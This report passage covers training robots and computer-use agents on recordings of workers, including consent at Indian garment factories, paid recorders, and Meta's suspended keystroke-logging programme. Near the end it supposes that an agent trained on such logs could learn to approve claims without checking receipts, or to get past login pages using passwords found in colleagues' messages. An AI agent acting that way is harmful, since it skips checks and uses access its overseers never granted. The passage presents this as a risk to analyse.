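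Averaging also gives a one-centimetre error in mid-air the same weight as one at the handle, although only the error at the handle is likely to leave the drawer shut.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot recordings the same and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. The error in predicting where the robot's wrist would go fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and the robot. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world-action model. Each model made 240 attempts, so the gains were only 13 or 14 more finished tasks for each model. Luck could explain part of such a small difference, though both models improved.

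The extra video did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist would turn or where the fingertips would go. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated hand positions obscure these smaller movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. This may be why better predictions of the wrist's path helped robots finish so few extra tasks, since a robot can reach the right place and still fail to grip the object. Zheng and colleagues did improve their robots by training on finger movements, but they had more than ten times as much footage.

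Prediction error is still useful for choosing between versions of a model. In both projects, versions with lower error tended to finish more tasks, though prediction error is a poor guide to how many more.

### When human recordings make a robot worse

Long and colleagues (2026), whose work Amirian and colleagues review, trained a VLA on robot recordings and clips from Ego4D, a public collection of everyday egocentric video. Adding the raw clips made the policy perform worse than training on robot recordings alone. The team then removed clips with an unsteady camera, which cut the footage from 3,976 hours to 1,893, and clips without a visible hand, which left 975 hours. Adding only the remaining clips made the policy perform better than training on robot recordings alone. The differences were only one or two percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence that poor footage can do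 harm than of how much.

DexWild, another project in the same review, used human recordings from 93 places to reach 68.5% success in unfamiliar surroundings, nearly four times the rate with robot recordings alone. But performance fell when human recordings made up too large a share of the training data.

Open-HumanWAM added 45,938 hours of human video to 14,618 hours of robot recordings and tested the model on 20 real tasks without any demonstrations of those tasks. Average success rose from 20% to 30.5%, but success at picking up a block fell from 80% to 30%. In another version, robot recordings made up half of every training batch instead of about a quarter. The paper emphasises that success on the ten hard tasks rose from 19% to 27%, but its task-by-task results show a fall from 42% to 31% on the ten easy ones, which left the overall average slightly lower, at 29%. The robot tried each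 task only ten times, so the results for single tasks are rough, but no one mixture was best for everything.

The choice of tasks involves a similar trade-off. Ma and colleagues found that human video brought larger gains when the variety of tasks and places grew along with the hours. When Sun and colleagues expanded their human recordings from 500 to 6,000 kinds of task, the robot handled new conditions and long jobs better but became less precise. For the same total hours, training on more footage of the 500 most common tasks gave better results on several measures than training on a wider selection. A developer who wants a precise sewing robot may therefore have good reason to record many hours of sewing.

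### What the scores leave out

The largest projects use footage of people in pretraining, then train the model on robot demonstrations of the particular job. The later training might remove a bad habit that the model picked up from factory video, or it might leave the habit in place. These experiments don't show which, because none of them measured whether a robot followed a workplace procedure or safety rule. They measured finished tasks, partial progress, prediction error and how well a policy performed in new conditions.

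The syringe task of Zheng and colleagues is fairly close to a real procedure. The robot earns points for picking up the syringe, aiming at the first tube, drawing liquid, injecting it into the second tube and throwing the syringe away. The robot is penalised for disturbing the deck in the card task, but not for spilling liquid in the syringe task. Under similar scoring, a robot that skipped an inspection but still put the part in the right place would get full marks.

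Prediction error could even reward the omission. If a machinist on video skips the guard check, a policy that makes the check counts as wrong, so the error would fall as the policy got better at copying both the machinist's skill and the skipped check. This worry is more than theoretical, because the robot in the egg-sorting experiment adopted a way of working that it could only have learned from people, although those people were following instructions to sort by colour. None of these experiments compared robots trained on careful workers with robots trained on careless ones.

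## What were factory workers told, and could they refuse?

At the Indian factories that journalists have examined most closely, managers gave workers several reasons for wearing head cameras, none of which involved robots. Workers who disliked the cameras could take them off, but supervisors told them to put them back on. Other people have recorded their work willingly, for money and with some idea of the purpose.

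### What consent requires

Putting on a camera when a supervisor holds one out is weak evidence of consent. To consent, a worker also has to know what the recording is for and who will get it. A tailor who thinks the factory wants to measure her speed has agreed, at most, to that. A cook might gladly help train a kitchen robot but object if the buyer of the recording makes weapons.

A worker has to be free to refuse without losing pay, shifts or her supervisor's goodwill. This is hard to arrange because the person asking often controls all three. Even if nobody threatens her, she may reasonably decide that refusing is unwise when everyone else on the line is wearing a camera and the supervisor keeps asking whether she will wear one.

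A worker's agreement should also cover a specific use. An employer could take footage meant for training a sewing robot and use it to rank staff by idle time, and a worker might accept the first use but not the second. Finally, she needs a way to withdraw her agreement. Stopping future recording is simple, but existing footage may already have gone to several buyers. Once a developer has trained a policy on a clip, deleting the clip doesn't remove what the policy learned from it.

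Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bengaluru, thinks individual consent is the wrong approach. She told Scroll that nobody can trace a particular worker's footage to the person it eventually harms, so workers should have collective rights over it. A robot that learned to sew in one factory could affect tailors everywhere, including any who refused the camera. Kapoor is right that no one can opt out of this alone, but individual consent still matters because the wearer gets the headache and has their conversations stored on a memory card.

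### The cameras at Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel

In late March and early April 2026, Egolab's cameras appeared in two garment factories outside Delhi. One belongs to Pearl Global, which employs more than 30,000 people, and the other to Pearl Apparel, an unrelated company with 500 to 600 workers at two units. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), which openDemocracy published first, draws on interviews with 20 workers from the two factories.

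At about nine each morning, a team of young people arrived and handed cameras to tailors and to the helpers who cut threads and pack garments. They took the cameras back at 5.30 pm. At Pearl Global, six to ten team members spread out over five floors.

Workers heard different explanations. Human resources staff at Pearl Apparel told tailors that clients would see the quality of their work and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. A manager in the same department said that staff had described the footage as training material for future workers because senior management had not told them its purpose. The camera team talked about calculating output and time. At Pearl Global, a supervisor told a young tailor, Sonu Kumar, that the footage was for "training", but didn't say who or what would be trained. Workers who spoke to Scroll had heard that the visitors wanted to know what they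 did during a shift and for how long. They didn't believe this because the factory already had security cameras.

Some of this was partly true, since Egolab did offer employers an efficiency report and the footage was for training. But a tailor could not have worked out from any of it that she was helping to build a sewing robot. Kumar said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known.

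Ankush Yadav, a young tailor at Pearl Apparel (The India Forum changed the workers' names), and his friends prised open the cameras, took out the memory cards and put them in their phones to see what was on them. They found three-minute clips of their hands and work, with everything they had said. Egolab says in its documents that it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. That could be true even though the workers heard their own voices, because Egolab could remove the sound later, but Yadav and his friends had no way to check whether it would.

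The clips showed what the cameras recorded but not where the footage would go. Workers at Pearl Apparel still guessed correctly. A manager there recalled giving them the official explanation and being told, "No, sir, it's for AI." At Pearl Global, most workers Scroll met made the connection only after a video of the cameras went viral and drew comments about robots.

By then many workers had other reasons to dislike the device. Its batteries sat near the temples and heated up, and one worker said it felt as if it were sucking their blood. Another disliked having to remove it before going to the toilet and being unable to talk to a spouse without the camera recording. This worker sometimes switched it off. At Pearl Apparel, Veena Devi took hers off because it hurt her head, but put it back on after her supervisor repeatedly asked her to. She and her colleagues asked several times what the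 cameras were for and got no answer.

Others refused less openly, by leaving the camera off after a toilet break or by repeatedly taking it off and putting it back on to spoil the footage. Senior managers phoned to ask why people weren't wearing the cameras throughout the shift. The manager who took these calls said that no worker wore a camera for all eight hours.

In April, strikes over low wages spread through Delhi's industrial belt. Pearl Global's workers stopped work for more than an hour, and the next morning over a thousand stood outside the gate until the company agreed to match the new minimum wage. The camera team kept recording for another day or two, with less and less cooperation. Both factories stopped the recording about two weeks after it began. The strikes were about pay and nobody has explained why the recording ended, so it is hard to tell how much the refusals contributed.

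Scroll and The India Forum don't report that either factory dismissed or fined anyone for refusing. But workers could only make the recording fail secretly and against repeated instructions, which suggests they weren't free to refuse openly.

The two reports disagree on some details. Scroll's interviewees described 12-hour shifts, monthly pay of 20,000 to 30,000 rupees and a camera they were supposed to wear from 10 am to 4 pm for one week. The India Forum describes eight-hour shifts, a tailor earning 15,108 rupees before the April rise, and recording that lasted two weeks. Different jobs and overtime might explain some of this. In both reports, workers say nobody had told them what the recording was for.

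Egolab's documents describe between 100 and 1,000 "volunteers" in each factory, who opt in and can withdraw at any time. But workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, verbally or in writing. When Scroll asked Arnav Kabra, Egolab's head of business operations, about this, he said the company had obtained consent for using the device, but "in our own way". He didn't explain how and did not respond to later calls. Even if he is right, workers who agreed to use the device did not necessarily agree to the sale of their footage to robot developers.

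Egolab might have been able to honour a request to withdraw. The visitors listed each camera's serial number beside the worker's factory ID, so the company could presumably have found and deleted one person's recordings. But a worker who didn't know who was collecting the footage, or why, would probably not have known to ask. The same list would have let an employer match a poor efficiency score to a name.

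Egolab, Build AI and the two Pearl companies did not answer openDemocracy's questions, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained a robot on the footage. The footage can't be part of Egocentric-100K, because Build AI published that collection in December 2025, before Egolab existed.

### A packer in Karur

The practice continued after the April publicity. In October, NPR met Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, who was packing aprons at the Texworth factory in Karur. Someone had told her to wear a GoPro, for the third time. She learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings would help train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

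Kirubakaran has worked at the factory for ten years. She works from about nine to six, six days a week, and earns $90 a month, or about 40 US cents an hour. She and her husband, a rickshaw driver, have raised two sons on their earnings, and she says this is the only job she knows how to do. Someone in her position could lose income by annoying a manager, even if the manager never mentions a penalty. NPR found that some workers sign up because they are paid by the hour for the data, but many others seem to record themselves because they were told to.

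Objectways, a data company with a large office in Karur, collects first-person footage and sells it to AI developers. In May, AFP reporters saw eight people wearing its head cameras and smart glasses in a textile factory in the town, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). Objectways' chief executive, Ravi Shankar, told NPR that his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees, and for isolated or exhausting ones, such as dusting remote solar panels or removing the stems from chillies.

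Packing aprons doesn't fit that description, at least in a factory where the same person has done it for a decade and relies on the work. Kirubakaran's job may be safe for some time anyway, because Shankar and Kapoor both expect robots to cost more than human workers in India. But the aprons are for an outside brand, which could one day have robots pack them somewhere else.

Companies that collect this footage argue that they have permission from factory management and compensate the business, according to GoodElectronics. Workers in the same investigation reported no extra pay. Management's permission to film in the factory doesn't replace the workers' own consent.

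### People who record for money

In May, representatives of Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, went from stall to stall at New Thippasandra market in Bengaluru, offering to pay people to wear an iPhone on a headband while they worked. In *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026), vendors recall hearing that the footage would train robots. Sushmitha, a tailor with her own shop, had also heard that robots might take over her job. She said this didn't feel okay, but she was getting paid for it now.

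The vendors could refuse more easily than the workers at Pearl because Instawork was not their employer. Sushmitha could have sent its representatives away and kept running her shop. But the agreement was entirely verbal, and the terms soon changed. Vendors started at 300 rupees an hour for five hours a day. Within days most were getting 200, and some heard that the rate would fall to 100. When Nagraj, a grocer, spoke to Kava, he had worn the camera for five days and been paid for two.

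Instawork replied that rates vary by time and place, and that everyone reviews the rate before accepting work. It also said that contributors can withdraw and ask it to delete their data. None of the vendors who spoke to Kava knew of any such process, so although it may well exist, it is of little use to them.

Clifton Rosario, vice-president of a national trade union council, cites a 1982 judgment of India's Supreme Court to argue that poverty can be a form of force. He concludes that a street vendor's agreement doesn't make the arrangement legitimate. Taken literally, this argument would cast doubt on almost any badly paid job, including the ones vendors would have to fall back on. It is more persuasive as a reason to put the terms in writing, since someone who needs the money is unlikely to quit when the rate drops.

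In China, 易 found that workers in Zhang's factory knew little about the recording except that it brought extra income. Many didn't care where the videos went. Their indifference may be genuine, but they might feel differently if they knew the videos were used to train robots.

Gig platforms make the choice more explicit, since people have to find the app and pick a task. People had downloaded Figure's Index more than 1.26 million times by October. In November, Memories.ai launched a similar platform, Memories Upload, with a camera that weighs under 45 grams and clips to the head, chest or wrist. The company told Shao that its network recorded more than a million hours in the platform's first month of testing. Mifeng, a Chinese data company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot, rents cameras to the public and pays for approved footage.

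| People recorded | Pay for recording | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at the Pearl factories | A carton of mango drink | Worn during normal shifts | The India Forum |
| Workers in Zhang's factory | 10 yuan an hour | On top of normal wages | 易 |
| Mifeng contributors | 20 to 45 yuan an hour | Approved footage only; camera rent of 19 to 39 yuan a day | 易 |
| Market vendors working for Instawork | 300 rupees an hour, later 200 for most | Verbal agreement | Kava |
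| A home recorder for Objectways | 250 rupees an hour | Her own housework | Dawn |

Mifeng's top rate is hard to reach because the base rate is only 20 yuan and the rest is a bonus that depends on how much footage the platform approves that day. 易 earned less than ten yuan for half an hour of wiping tables and similar chores. Someone who had rented a camera for that work at the promotional price of 19 yuan a day would have lost money that day, and the minimum rental is a week.

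In China, an hour of data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan. Zhang's ten yuan an hour is 3% to 10% of that price, and Mifeng's base rate is 7% to 20% of it. 易 warns against treating the difference as profit. The seller also has to pay for cameras, find workplaces, manage people, and clean, label and check the video. Customers can also reject footage the seller has already paid to make. If they accepted only half of what Zhang recorded, her pay would come to 20 yuan for each hour sold.

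There is no comparable market price for India, but Scroll quotes an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion on 100 million to 1 billion hours of egocentric data. That works out to $15 an hour at the low end and $50 at the high end. The Objectways home recorder earns a little over two dollars an hour, roughly 5% to 15% of that. The workers at Pearl received no money for the footage.

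### The case for recording

For some people this is good money. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, the home recorder in the table, straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes in her kitchen in Chennai. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked AFP, in the article Dawn published. She earns more than five times Kirubakaran's hourly wage for work she would do anyway, and thinks she may get a robot herself one day.

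Recording can also be a full-time job. Instawork has advertised jobs in Bengaluru performing scripted kitchen tasks in a rented flat, with training and a supervisor. They pay 25,000 rupees a month, much more than Kumar earned as a tailor. In Objectways' studio in Karur, Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, films herself folding towels about 90 times a day, in clips of around four minutes. She called the job "tolerable", though she feels as if she is always wearing a camera.

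Supporters also expect robots to take over work that people would be better off without. Shankar told AFP that some jobs are "supposed to be taken over" so that people can do better things. Few people would choose to spend their days removing chilli stems. Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, another data company, imagines a welder in India managing a welding robot in Prague.

For that to happen, someone would have to retrain the welder and then give them the job. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, told NPR he doubts that India's policies can adapt fast enough to move workers into new occupations. Ponni, who has made flower garlands by a Bengaluru roadside for ten years and has also been paid to wear a phone, expects trouble for the next generation doing similar work. Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026) reports an objection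 from India's oldest trade union, which says that using workers to build automation tools adds to the exploitation they already face.

The case for recording is therefore strongest when the people wearing the cameras get the money and know what the recordings are for. Not telling a packer the purpose doesn't benefit her, though it might help the collector by making recruitment easier, as Kumar's answer suggests.

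### Consent statements in published datasets

A developer who downloads a public dataset can't interview the workers, so they have to rely on what the collector wrote about consent. Hughes and colleagues state that every worker recorded for RoboCap-10k signed an informed consent form, took part voluntarily and received compensation on top of normal wages. Each partner business also signed a data agreement before recording started. The partner in each country is responsible for complying with local labour and privacy law.

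If this is accurate, the RoboCap workers were treated much better than those at Pearl. But the statement doesn't include the form's wording or the amount of compensation. The form could explain robot training and open publication in plain language, or it could obscure both in a general permission to use video. Local organisers recruited businesses, and the businesses' existing employees wore the hats, so some workers may have felt that their employer had already decided.

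It would be especially useful to know how many people declined. If 40 workers in a factory of 200 said no and kept their jobs and shifts, refusing was a realistic choice. If all 200 signed, they might have been enthusiastic or felt they had to. Egolab also described its wearers as volunteers. That is no reason to think the RoboCap statement is false, but it shows why a collector's claim needs support from interviews, an outside audit or at least a copy of the form.

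Amirian and colleagues report that every contributor to HubEgo-100K agreed to let their recordings be used to train and evaluate AI and robotics systems. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting models may automate parts of the trades shown. Half of the contributors recorded less than 22 minutes, which is consistent with people being free to stop. Hub Labs, the company behind the dataset, pays contributors, but the paper doesn't give the amount.

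Universities normally have an ethics committee check a study's consent form before researchers record anyone. Amirian and colleagues address ethical review in the dataset's datasheet, a standard questionnaire for documenting training data. They answer that a company collected the recordings and that this was not an institutional human-subjects study, and they report no outside review. That left the company, Hub Labs, to decide alone whether its consent form was adequate, though it doesn't mean that Hub Labs misled anyone.

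Contributors agreed to let their footage be used to train and evaluate AI and robotics systems, but the dataset's licence permits any purpose, including commercial ones. A company could put a plumber's footage in an advertisement without breaching the licence, even though the plumber's agreement didn't cover advertising.

Withdrawing consent is even harder. The original datasheet questionnaire includes a question about whether people can revoke their consent, but the HubEgo-100K version omits it. Each contributor has a code that links all their clips, so Hub Labs could leave someone out of the next release, but it could not recall copies that developers had already downloaded. RoboCap-10k has the same licence and the same problem.

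### Co-workers and customers on camera

A consent form covers only the person who signs it. A head camera in a workshop also films whoever is at the next bench, so a worker who refuses to wear one may still appear in a neighbour's footage all day. Nagraj's camera filmed customers handing him money.

Hughes and colleagues deal with this by blurring faces. Ordinary face-detection software does badly on their footage because the cameras point down at people through lenses that distort the edges of the picture. So they trained their own detector and tested it on 1,336 faces. At the setting used for the release, it found 77% of them, compared with 25% for a standard detector. Their detector found only 51% of the smallest faces.

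A more sensitive setting would have found 88% of all the faces. It would also have blurred something other than a face, often a hand or the object it was holding, about once every five frames instead of once every 20. The team chose the less sensitive setting to keep the hands visible, because developers want the data for the hands. Their software also tracks each detected face through neighbouring frames and blurs it there, which should cover some of the faces the detector misses. People who know a worker may still recognise them by their clothes, build or usual place on the line.

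Amirian and colleagues remove footage of bystanders instead. AI models check one frame every two to six seconds for children, private text and other people's faces. If a face appears in two or more checked frames in a row, the software removes that stretch plus five seconds on either side. If it appears in only one, the whole segment stays out of the release. This is stricter than blurring, although someone who walks past between two checks could still appear in the released video. Like RoboCap-10k, HubEgo-100K leaves out sound.

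Workers at Pronto, a home-services company, have worn cameras in customers' homes. The privacy rules all relate to the customer, according to Human Rights Research. The consent process largely leaves out the worker wearing the camera. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology is examining how Pronto collects its data.

Blurring faces before release doesn't limit what an employer learns from the original footage. In a sample report on efficiency for factory owners, Egolab noted that workers from other stations had gathered near "the wearer of CAM 02" between 2 and 3.30 pm. Those workers appeared in a report on idle time even though they had not worn cameras.

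## What happened when Meta recorded its office staff?

A few weeks after Egolab's cameras appeared in the factories outside Delhi, Meta began recording the computers of its office staff in the United States. These employees are far better paid than the tailors, and Meta told them the recordings would train AI agents, but it did not let them refuse. Two months later, it suspended the programme after a staff petition and a leak of the recordings inside the company.

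### Why computer logs suit computer-use agents

Computer logs record the same clicks and keystrokes that a computer-use agent has to produce, so they need no retargeting. Suppose an employee claims back $46 for a taxi:

| On the screen | Logged action |
|---|---|
| An expense form with an empty category box | Click on the box |
| A dropdown list of categories | Click on "Local travel" |
| An empty box for the amount | Type 46.00 |
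| A button for attaching a receipt | Click on the button |
| A list of files | Double-click on the taxi receipt |
| The completed form | Click on "Submit" |

A row can serve as a training example only if its picture shows the screen just before the action. A click at the same point might submit a form in one program and delete a file in another. Meta's tool took only occasional snapshots, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. A developer might therefore need other information about what the employee was clicking on. The log also doesn't record why the employee chose "Local travel" rather than, say, "Client travel".

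As with robots, developers can't find much of this data online. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, as saying in 2024 that no pool of valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere". Some companies collect finished work instead. In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload samples of real work products, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers to capture mouse movements*. A finished spreadsheet shows an agent what to produce but not how to produce it.

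### The announcement

A Meta researcher announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in an internal memo on April 21, describing a tool that would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work-related apps and websites. According to the memo, Meta's models still struggled with basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help just by doing their normal work. Neowin reported that the recorded apps included Gmail, Google Chat, the programming editor VSCode and Metamate, Meta's internal assistant.

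The day before, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had described a larger goal of having agents "primarily do the work" while employees directed, reviewed and helped improve them. The agents would learn from the moments when an employee felt the need to step in.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the company would use the recordings only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. He also said safeguards would protect sensitive content, but did not say what they would exclude.

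The most popular staff comment under the announcement asked how to opt out. Bosworth replied that they could not do so on a work laptop, according to Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'*. When employees asked about private information in Gmail, he suggested that anyone concerned could avoid checking personal email on their work computer.

That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 positions unfilled. On May 18, the company told staff that it would move another 7,000 people to new AI projects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026). The layoffs began two days later. One new team of about 2,000 people was to build AI tools from the MCI recordings. Meta said that the team's members would be safe from the layoffs, but told managers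 that participation was not optional.

Agents trained on MCI recordings can't have replaced the 8,000, because Meta had only just started recording when it confirmed the layoffs. But employees had good reason to worry about later cuts, because Meta was reducing its workforce while recording them to build agents that would do most of the work.

### The wider scope and the petition

By late May, staff had learned that MCI recorded more than they had first understood. Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling saw internal documents listing more than 200 apps and websites. The tool also captured the contents of emails and direct messages sent to US staff, including those from colleagues abroad whose own computers did not have the tool.

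Some employees complained that MCI had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days. A day's typing is less than a megabyte of data, so most of this traffic was presumably screen images or other content. Meta declined to say how much data it was collecting.

Meta told staff that it would separate the recordings from information identifying the employee, and that it therefore couldn't find or delete one person's data. This separation gives limited protection, because a private conversation often reveals who is talking, and it prevents staff from withdrawing their recordings later. Egolab's list of cameras and factory IDs, by contrast, made deletion possible but also made it easy to identify a worker.

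One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse MCI's log files and posted the results internally. She found that Meta had added MCI to its existing security software, which gave the tool access to code changes, web addresses, the times when a computer was asleep and anything an employee copied and pasted. She also found that MCI stored this information unencrypted. Other employees repeated the analysis and got the same results. A Meta spokesperson called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about them, and the post later disappeared.

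More than 1,000 employees had signed a petition against MCI by May 20, and the total eventually passed 1,800. That is a little over 2% of the 78,000 people Meta employed before the layoffs, but a larger share of the US staff Meta recorded. Opposition was probably wider than the petition shows. Employees who described the petition to reporters asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, and others may not have signed for the same reason.

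In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes, allowed some to request exemptions and promised stronger privacy protections, according to a memo described in Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). An employee could now book a medical appointment, for example, without MCI recording it. The petitioners still wanted Meta to scrap the programme.

### The leak and the suspension

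On June 18, an employee discovered that people throughout Meta could open data collected by MCI. Outlook Business reports that Meta's first attempt to fix the problem failed. The company suspended the programme on June 22.

According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, an internal security notice listed 45,000 database tables of employee data. The tables included private conversations, transcriptions, the full text of requests to AI models, and information about people and their performance. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. Bosworth admitted the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review.

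The petition had warned that collecting this data could lead to breaches and unauthorised disclosure. Bosworth later said there had been no breach, meaning that nobody outside Meta had got in. He said a researcher had put a transformed version of the data in the wrong place. His explanation shows that a researcher with legitimate access could defeat the safeguards by accident, but it leaves open whether the original logs were unencrypted, as the employee's analysis had found.

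The leak also weakened Meta's assurance about performance assessments. There is no evidence that any manager used MCI data to judge someone, but for a time only managers' willingness to follow the rules prevented it.

In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended MCI rather than cancelled it, and that participation would be optional if Meta resumed it. Meta has not said how it used the recordings or whether it trained a model on them.

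### Knowing the purpose without being able to refuse

Unlike the tailors at Pearl, Meta's staff knew who was recording them and that the recordings would train AI, and at least one of them could examine the logs herself. But they could refuse only by leaving the company, at a time when Meta and other technology companies were cutting jobs. One engineer wrote in a widely shared note that recording screens without consent was exploitative. Consent requires telling people what a recording is for, but what Meta told its staff was closer to a notice of what was going to happen.

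It is also unclear whether staff knew the whole purpose of the recording. The announcement emphasised dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a company meeting that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. Using a dropdown menu doesn't require unusual intelligence, so his argument makes more sense if Meta also wanted agents to learn how its employees make decisions. The employee who analysed the logs thought the data could support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job".

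The staff's main advantage over the tailors was that they could object openly within the company. Mack Ward, a software engineer, posted under his own name urging colleagues to sign the petition, and more than 2,000 people liked the post. At Pearl, workers had mostly resisted by quietly taking the cameras off.

In The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed 'where it wasn't supposed to go'*, Bosworth says Meta widened the opt-outs because MCI was collecting too many examples of the same thing, when variety matters far more than volume. Robot researchers have found much the same with repetitive footage. Bosworth also says that Meta added the opt-outs a couple of weeks after the launch and that employees could keep pausing for as long as they liked. However, the June memo came about six weeks after the launch and followed weeks of complaints.

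Both reasons could be true. If recordings of thousands of people filling in similar forms add little to a model, Meta loses little by letting some of them stop, and the petition gave it a reason to do so. The suspension is harder to credit to the petition, because it came only after the leak. Still, collective pressure probably helped turn a programme with no opt-out into one that Meta says would be voluntary. No individual employee had changed the terms by asking Bosworth.

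### What an agent might learn about company rules

Nobody has published a test of an agent trained on MCI recordings, so we can only reason about how such training would affect rule-following. Suppose the taxi claim goes to a manager who must check the receipt before approving it. The manager has 30 claims waiting and clicks "Approve" on each one without opening the receipts. The log pairs each claim form with a click on "Approve". An agent trained by behaviour cloning on many logs like this would learn to approve claims without checking the receipts, including false claims.

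The manager, like the machinist whose colleague had already checked the guard, may have had a good reason that the recording doesn't show. Perhaps she knew that the finance department checks every receipt later.

A developer who knows the rule can search computer logs for approvals where the manager never opened the receipt, and remove them from the training data. A missed guard check is much harder to find in factory video from a moving head camera. But a log can't show whether someone read a document they opened. A receipt might stay on the screen for a minute because the manager is studying it or because she has left her desk.

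Recordings of password sharing could teach an agent a more dangerous habit. Suppose an employee can't get into a system, asks a colleague for a password in a chat and types it into the login page. Because the work gets done, the recording looks like a successful demonstration. An agent could learn from it to get past login pages by searching messages for passwords. If the agent can read many people's messages, it could get into far more systems than the employee could. The model might also memorise the password. Meta's staff had listed passwords among the things they feared MCI would capture.

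Meta's stated aim of teaching agents keyboard shortcuts is harmless by comparison. Pressing two keys to copy a sentence has the same result as using a menu, whereas approving a claim without reading it skips a check. Both kinds of shortcut save time, so a developer would have to separate them before training.

The 30-minute pause could also affect what an agent learns. An employee about to share a password might pause the recording because she knows she is breaking a rule. But a manager who always approves claims without reading them may no longer notice the habit, so it would stay in the data.

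Bosworth's plan to learn from employees' interventions could correct such habits or make them worse. An agent learns something useful if a manager stops it from approving a claim without a receipt. But if the agent insists on a receipt and a busy manager overrides it, it may learn not to ask next time. Managers would probably notice a delayed claim more often than a skipped check.

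## What does the law require before workers are recorded for AI training?

Legislators wrote most privacy laws with customer records and security cameras in mind, so employers and data companies must work out how these laws apply to filming workers for robot training. Suppose a factory films its tailors' hands while they sew, blurs any faces, removes the sound and sells the video to a robot developer abroad. A lawyer would ask whether a tailor can validly agree to this, whether the factory can go ahead without her agreement, and whether the finished video still counts as information about her. The answers differ between countries, and in India they will change in May 2027.

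### India before and after May 2027

India's Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but most of it is not yet in force. The official text gives three start dates (India Code, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023). The definitions and the sections creating a regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect on 13 November 2025. A year later, companies could start applying to become consent managers, which will help people give and withdraw consent (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026). The rules on notice, consent, employment and deletion begin on 13 May 2027. *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma) gives the same date for the main obligations. The Board may not be ready by then, because it still had nobody to run it on 14 November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson,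 members*, 2026).

Until the new rules start, an older regime under the Information Technology Act of 2000 remains in force, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. Rules made under that law in 2011 require written consent before a company collects sensitive data, including biometrics. They count hand measurements as biometrics only when someone uses them to check a person's identity. A factory that films how its tailors sew isn't doing that, so it probably doesn't need their written consent today. Employees can claim compensation if an employer's careless security causes them a wrongful loss, according to *Negotiating Digitalised Workplaces*, a Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung handbook by Padmar and Kumar (2026). The new Act will repeal that right in May 2027, and its fines will go to the government, not to the worker.

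From then on, the Act will require consent that is "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous". The factory will have to tell each tailor what it is collecting and why, in a notice available in English or any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. If a tailor later complains, the company will have to prove that it gave her the notice and that she agreed, so Egolab's assurance that it got consent in its own way would not be enough.

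The factory might try to avoid asking for consent by relying on an exception in the Act, which lets an employer use personal data without consent "for the purposes of employment" or to protect itself from loss or liability. An earlier bill used the looser phrase "purposes related to" employment. Economic Laws Practice's *Processing employee-related data* (2026) argues that the change probably narrows the exception to things an employer needs to do to employ someone, such as paying wages. The law firm thinks an employer would need consent to share staff data with affiliated companies for marketing. Selling footage of a tailor to a robot developer is even less connected with employing her.

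Pasi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Egolab in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap*, arguing that an employer could plausibly justify an efficiency report as protection against loss, but not the sale of the same footage to AI companies. That reading still gives employers wide freedom to monitor people, which is one reason IT for Change's *Rights Concerns Ignored in Data Law* criticises the exception. Employers also can't safely rely on a clause in the job contract. Saruparia and Kachhawaha (2026) argue in *Why Employment Surveillance Clauses Are Void, Not Just Risky, Under DPDP Regime* that clauses authorising surveillance, including keystroke logging, will have no legal force. No court has ruled on these questions because the provisions haven't taken effect.

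The Act's consent rules also don't apply to processing that is necessary for research, as long as nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the work meets official standards. A robot developer might describe its training as research. The government can also exempt start-ups from the duties to give notice and to delete data they no longer need, and many of the companies collecting egocentric data are start-ups.

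The sale abroad would face few obstacles. Indian companies may send personal data to any country unless the government has restricted transfers there. Once the video has left India, the Act covers a foreign developer only if its use of the data is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. The Act would not cover an American company training a robot for American factories.

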